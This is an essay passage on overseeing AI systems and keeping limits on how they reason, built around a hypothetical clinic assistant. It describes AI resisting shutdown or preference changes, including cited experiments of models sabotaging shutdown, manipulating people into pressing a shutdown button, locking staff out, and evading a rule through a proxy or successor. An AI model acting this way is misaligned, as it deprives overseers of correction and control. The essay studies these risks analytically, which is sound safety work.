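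In a discussion of the essay, he also agreed that the restriction should apply to running a model, not to every way of thinking about it. An AI could reason abstractly about what a person would do, as long as that reasoning also passed the test. But proving that a complicated computation isn't a person would require at least a partial theory of what makes something a person.

One-sided tests are more practical for the patient's other requests. The clinic could clear every run in which B had no personal information about her, and every run too short to include a second draft. It could then use probes and human investigators on the rest. If most runs passed, far fewer compliant runs would be left to cause false alarms.

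### Will checking become harder?

The UK AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and other organisations about how well people will be able to oversee AI. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues conclude in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) that current oversight depends on features of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers act. They identify more than twenty ways this could happen.

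UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that current oversight methods largely work well for today's systems. They work because models mostly reason in text, have a limited ability to game tests, and have internal representations that people can interpret. None of these features is guaranteed to last, and some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure many of them. Some pressures are already visible, such as frontier models getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour.

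Methods that read activations could eventually make up for some of this. Taylor reports that developers have started using probes in some products, while more advanced methods remain experimental. Many of the experts thought that training models to be honest and open about their own behaviour could become central to oversight, given enough effort. They disagreed about whether such honesty would carry over from training to real use, and about whether models that reason entirely in their activations will replace those that reason in text.

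The report is mainly about detecting dangerous behaviour, and a model's actions provide some evidence of that even if every other source fails. Someone with an intrinsic process preference can't rely on that evidence, so the weakening of the other sources matters more to her. How useful each kind of evidence is to her depends on what she has asked for.

| Evidence | Not modelling her in detail | Not looking for manipulative options | Reasoning legibly |
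|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour under varied inputs | Shows whether facts about her change the message, but misses a model that never affects it | Can catch manipulative messages, but misses options the system tried and rejected | Shows whether answers are right, but little about how the system reached them |
| The model's own reports | May leave out much of what it has inferred | Untested for searches, so a "no" carries little weight | May give a clear account that isn't the true one |
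| Chain of thought | Reveals modelling only if the system writes it down | Reveals written trials, but short ones may leave no text | Shows whether the text is readable, but not whether it is complete |
| Activations | Can reveal particular traits, but nobody has defined "in detail" | Probes would need correctly labelled examples of such searches | Can reveal considerations missing from the text |
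| Limits on design or computation | Can rule out a model of her if the system has no information about her | Can rule out many trials in one run, but not searches during training | Can force long reasoning into text, but can't make the text clear |

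## Would an AI keep such limits, and what would they cost?

Suppose the clinic is satisfied that System B no longer tests messages on a model of the patient, and then asks B to help build its replacement. B could write the rule against such testing into the new system, or leave it out because more patients turn up without it. The choice would depend on whether B cares about the rule for its own sake, and on how much the rule reduces attendance.

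### Scoring plans on more than their results

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes sketches an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, a standard toy example, but which still lets people switch it off. The AI scores each possible plan on how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and on how well it fits the idea "the humans will remain in control". It combines the two scores and picks a plan that does well on both.

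Byrnes leaves open how to combine them. The simplest way is a weighted average,

*wR* + (1 − *w*)*C*,

where *R* is the score for results, *C* is the score for control and *w* is the weight on results. Suppose B can send ordinary reminders (*R* = 0.7, *C* = 0.95) or lock the staff out of the booking system so that nobody can cancel its messages (*R* = 1, *C* = 0.1). B will send the reminders as long as *w* is below about 0.74. But if a more capable B finds a version of the lockout with *R* = 10, *w* has to be below about 0.08. A weight that keeps one system safe can therefore fail in a stronger one. The clinic could instead have B discard every plan with *C* below 0.9 before it compares results. Then no result could make up for a loss of control, but B might still choose a bad plan that it had wrongly scored above 0.9.

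An AI might also rewrite itself to remove the second score. Byrnes replies that it would have to plan to do so, and that such a plan would score very badly on human control, as would a plan to build an uncontrollable successor. He admits that this doesn't cover an AI that makes the change by accident. He also leaves open whether an AI could learn the idea of human control well enough. He suggests that it could learn the idea from books and videos, as people do, and give a plan a lower score or ask for help when the idea no longer clearly applies in a strange case.

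Control is a matter of behaviour, so a patient who objects to B's trials would need a different second score, such as how well a plan fits "nobody tests messages on a model of her". This is harder, as a discussion under Byrnes's essay shows. Byrnes had suggested that a score could depend on what happens inside the AI's own algorithm. A commenter replied with the example of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. People who want an AI that simply plays tit-for-tat don't want one that simulates many strategies and then picks tit-for-tat, because that AI is running a search. Likewise, if B runs forty trials and concludes that it should write reminders without trials, it has already broken the rule. B would have to apply the second score to each step of its thinking before taking it, not only to finished plans.

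### The demand for a mathematical version

Another commenter told Byrnes that if his proposal was coherent, he should "write it down in math". Researchers at MIRI had tried for years to describe an AI that is corrigible, meaning that it doesn't resist when people switch it off or change its goals. The commenter thought Byrnes had probably underestimated how hard this is because his proposal was too vague to be shown wrong.

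*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) shows what can go wrong. It reproduces online material that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose an AI should pursue one goal until someone presses a button, and then shut down cleanly. A programmer might give it a single combined goal, which counts success at the task if nobody presses the button and success at shutting down if somebody does. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the scores the AI expects in these two cases, and *p* the probability that someone presses the button. The AI expects a total of

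(1 − *p*)*u*₁ + *pu*₂ = *u*₁ + *p*(*u*₂ − *u*₁).

If *u*₂ is larger, the AI gains by getting someone to press the button, for example by frightening them. If *u*₁ is larger, it gains by preventing this. The programmer could rescale the scores so that both equal 10, but if a setback then lowers *u*₁ to 6, the AI gains 4 points by getting someone to press the button. Yudkowsky and Soares report that mathematicians at their workshops found no really good solution, but add that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory.

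Byrnes replied to the commenter that he couldn't even write down a mathematical theory of "going to the football game", which covers the journey, the match and what comes afterwards, yet people still want to go to football games and plan to do so. He had meant to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, not to show that it would succeed. He had become somewhat more sceptical of it over the previous two years.

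*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* also expects people to teach corrigibility through training, and doubts that anyone would fully understand a mathematical representation of it. But it notes with concern that people who try to describe corrigibility come up with different concepts, many of which look unworkable.

The button example justifies some of the commenter's demand, because the problem is easy to miss until someone writes down the formula. But the example shows only that some simple designs fail. People don't need a formula to care about both results and how they achieve them, though nobody has tested whether they would still care about both if they could rewrite their own minds.

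### Do capable systems come to care only about results?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the tension to get worse as AIs become more capable. They think solving hard problems consists largely of finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles, and that a programmer's rule is one more obstacle. They therefore call corrigibility "anti-natural", and expect that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible would probably ruin at least one of the two.

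They also argue that an AI will protect whatever goals it has, just as a person would refuse a pill that made her want to murder people, even though she would enjoy the murders after taking it. This partly supports Byrnes, because if B truly cared about not running trials, it would refuse a change that made it stop caring. But it is difficult to get B to care in the first place, because training may only teach it something that looks similar.

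In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes considers three reasons why advanced AIs might end up caring purely about results:

- AIs that care only about results might outcompete the others. Byrnes expects a single AI to gain enough power to prevent rivals, and thinks it could do this with mixed motives. The mathematician John von Neumann didn't care only about results, but Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast copies of him could stop anyone from building another AI.
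- When an AI reflects on its preferences, those about results might crowd out the rest. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all her intelligence to be one, and doesn't treat friendship as a rule with loopholes.
- Training favours high scores, and the highest-scoring system might be one that pursues the score and nothing else. Byrnes finds this "real and scary" for rewards that ignore what happens inside the AI. He hopes that a different kind of reward could avoid it, but the science of such rewards is underdeveloped.

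A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* restated the argument about reflection in terms of successors. An AI that wants more people to live will want its successor to want this too, but an AI that is only averse to committing murder itself may build a successor without that aversion. The commenter compared this aversion to disgust at picking up insects, which doesn't stop people from asking someone else to do it.

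B's behavior therefore depends largely on how it understands the patient's request. If B takes it to mean "I must not run trials", it could have another program run them. If B takes it to mean "there should be as few trials as possible", it would have a reason to pass the rule on, but also to sabotage the assistants at other clinics. In reply to the commenter, Byrnes suggested that a sense of responsibility might carry over to successors, since someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has been a bad friend even if the robot pulls the trigger. B would then neither run trials itself nor have them run by anything it builds or instructs.

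The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. He accepts that an AI might get around a ban on lying by finding a harmful plan that involves no lies. He also argues that an AI will break a limit when enough is at stake if it gives the limit too little weight, and may become too cautious to be useful if it gives the limit too much. He would therefore avoid absolute prohibitions.

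But Carlsmith thinks limits on actions can work despite errors that would be disastrous in a goal. A program can recognise cats reliably without having exactly the human concept of a cat. Small errors in its concept would matter much more if it had to search for the most catlike image. An AI that only has to recognise and reject forbidden actions is more like the program that recognises cats. This is encouraging for a rule against trials, unless B is also searching for a way to get the same result that falls just outside the rule.

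### Did Byrnes describe Yudkowsky's view correctly?

Byrnes had offered his three arguments as possible reasons why Yudkowsky and others expect advanced AIs to care purely about results. The same commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never said this, and that none of the links Byrnes gave supported it. Byrnes pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky describes some behaviour as visibly self-defeating. He argued that any behaviour satisfies some preference, so Yudkowsky must have been assuming that preferences are about the future. The commenter replied that Yudkowsky usually makes clear what the people in his examples want, and even allows that someone might value how it feels to make a decision.

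Byrnes remained unconvinced, but added a note to his essay saying he might have misread Yudkowsky. The commenter's reading fits the argument about obstacles better. An AI can get around a rule even if it cares about things other than results, as long as it cares about some result more than the rule and is good at finding ways to achieve it.

### Which premises could experiments test?

Researchers can already test whether training a model to succeed at tasks weakens other limits, and whether a model with a limit passes it on when it trains a successor. They can also measure how much a limit reduces performance.

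The evidence is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and say that informed people had predicted such behaviour long before. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* replied that a later study found models of roughly equal capability that didn't behave this way. Commenters also disagreed about a Palisade Research experiment in which models sabotaged their own shutdown. The AI researcher Neel Nanda had concluded that the models were mostly confused about their instructions, but a Palisade employee replied that some models still did this after very explicit instructions. If models of similar capability differ this much, capability alone doesn't explain resistance, and developers may be able to influence it through training.

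No safe experiment can show whether a limit would survive in an AI that could defeat everyone who might correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to testing a future dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town whose residents can still throw him out. Byrnes expects that a single AI will be able to stop all rivals, and nobody can test that in advance either.

### Should people be able to remove the limit?

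If B cares about the patient's rule enough to protect it, B might also resist people who have good reasons to change it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms of MIRI argues for an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no other values. He expects any other preference to become distorted as an AI improves itself, and eventually to lead to a violent takeover attempt. His design is much stricter than Byrnes's, in which only one of the two scores is for deference.

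Harms's design would protect the patient only as long as the clinic wanted it to. B would stop running trials when the clinic told it to and start again if the clinic changed its mind. A patient who distrusts the clinic might prefer an AI that refuses, but a refusal she welcomes could later prevent someone from correcting a serious mistake, so she would do better to rely on a law that binds the clinic.

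Deference can itself include a preference about how an AI thinks. According to *Corrigibility*, an AI should let people correct it without trying to influence how, rather than work out how they would ideally correct it and make the correction itself. Both methods might produce the same corrected system, but only the first leaves the decision to people, and it doesn't require a detailed model of them.

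### When process preferences conflict

Even an AI that reliably keeps its limits can't satisfy every process preference at once. It can't explain something clearly without some idea of what the listener already knows, or avoid manipulating people without knowing what manipulates them. A readable record of its reasoning about a patient may reveal things she told the clinic in confidence. Someone who asks an AI for therapy may want it to understand her in depth.

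Suppose the patient's blood test comes back positive for an infection, and she asks B what it means. Her messages suggest that she thinks "positive" is good news and that she is afraid of hospitals because her mother died in one. A good explanation would correct the mistake without alarming her, but B can only write it if it models what she believes and fears.

A fixed ban on such inferences is the easiest rule to check, since the clinic can keep her messages from B. But B would then send every patient the same explanation, and she might go on thinking she is well. For mind crime, though, a fixed ban is the only suitable rule, because she can't consent on behalf of a being B might create by simulating her.

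The clinic could ask for her consent instead, which would allow for differences between patients. But this creates the same problem as the shutdown button. If B expects to score 0.9 with her permission and 0.8 without it, it gains by persuading her to agree, so a nurse, not B, should ask her. The default setting also matters. Suppose 300 of the clinic's 1,000 patients would like B to model them in this way, 200 would object and the rest don't mind. If half of each group never change the setting, a default of "no" leaves 150 people without help they would like, and a default of "yes" leads B to model 100 people who object.

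Limits by context would let B model what she understands when it explains a result, but not when it tries to get her to attend. This probably comes closest to what she wants. The boundary is unclear if she asks why treatment matters, because a good answer will also persuade her. The clinic could make the limit firmer by using one assistant to explain results and another to write reminders, and never giving the second her messages or anything the first has inferred from them.

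The assistant that explains the patient's result will probably mention her mother's death in its reasoning. If the clinic deletes that mention, a reviewer can't tell whether the assistant used the death to reassure or frighten her. A nurse who already has access to her medical record could read the full reasoning, while outside auditors see an edited version. The auditors would learn less, but the patient would not have to reveal her history to strangers.

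The clinic could reasonably use all three rules by banning anything close to simulating a person, setting limits by context for ordinary work, and requiring consent for the deeper understanding that someone might want from therapy.

### What would the limits cost?

Byrnes accepts that an AI which also cares about human control will make fewer paperclips than one that cares only about paperclips. He sees this as unavoidable and not a flaw in the design, since the AI could still invent things, make long-term plans and fix its own code. He worries more about the measures needed to make the design reliable, such as keeping people involved in the AI's decisions.

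A limit can't raise the best possible score on a fixed measure, because the best permitted option can't be better than the best option overall. But a lower score isn't always a real loss. In the loan experiment with MONA, a model that couldn't use nationality lost about 30 percentage points of accuracy that a bank trying to avoid discrimination would gladly do without.

Several results from 2025 and 2026 help to estimate the cost of particular limits:

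- **Computing power:** If looped networks save as much as the studies Kahn mentions found, a developer who avoids them would need 2 to 10 times as much computing power for the same work.
- **Length:** When Anwar and colleagues made a model's brief reasoning more informative, they gave back a fifth of the words that brevity had saved. If the original reasoning took 1,000 words and the brief version 500, the repaired version would take about 600.
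- **Accuracy:** Neither concept ablation nor Prasad and colleagues' use of probes as a reward cost the models much performance.
- **Money:** Those probes cost roughly 1% of the estimate for having a stronger model check everything.

These figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be combined into a general estimate of what is lost by making reasoning legible or restricting it. They suggest that the loss can be small when the changes to training are modest, but could be large if an efficient kind of network has to be given up.

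Competition could make even a small loss of performance hard for a clinic to accept. If System A brings in 80% of patients and System B brings in 90%, a clinic that chooses A will have 100 more missed appointments for every 1,000 it books. Byrnes's reply about a single dominant AI doesn't apply to this clinic, which can't stop its rivals from using B. Carlsmith points out that the pressure on an AI to abandon its limits depends on how much it loses by keeping them, and the same is true of the clinic. A law that applied the limit to every clinic would remove the rivals' advantage, although patients would still miss the extra appointments.
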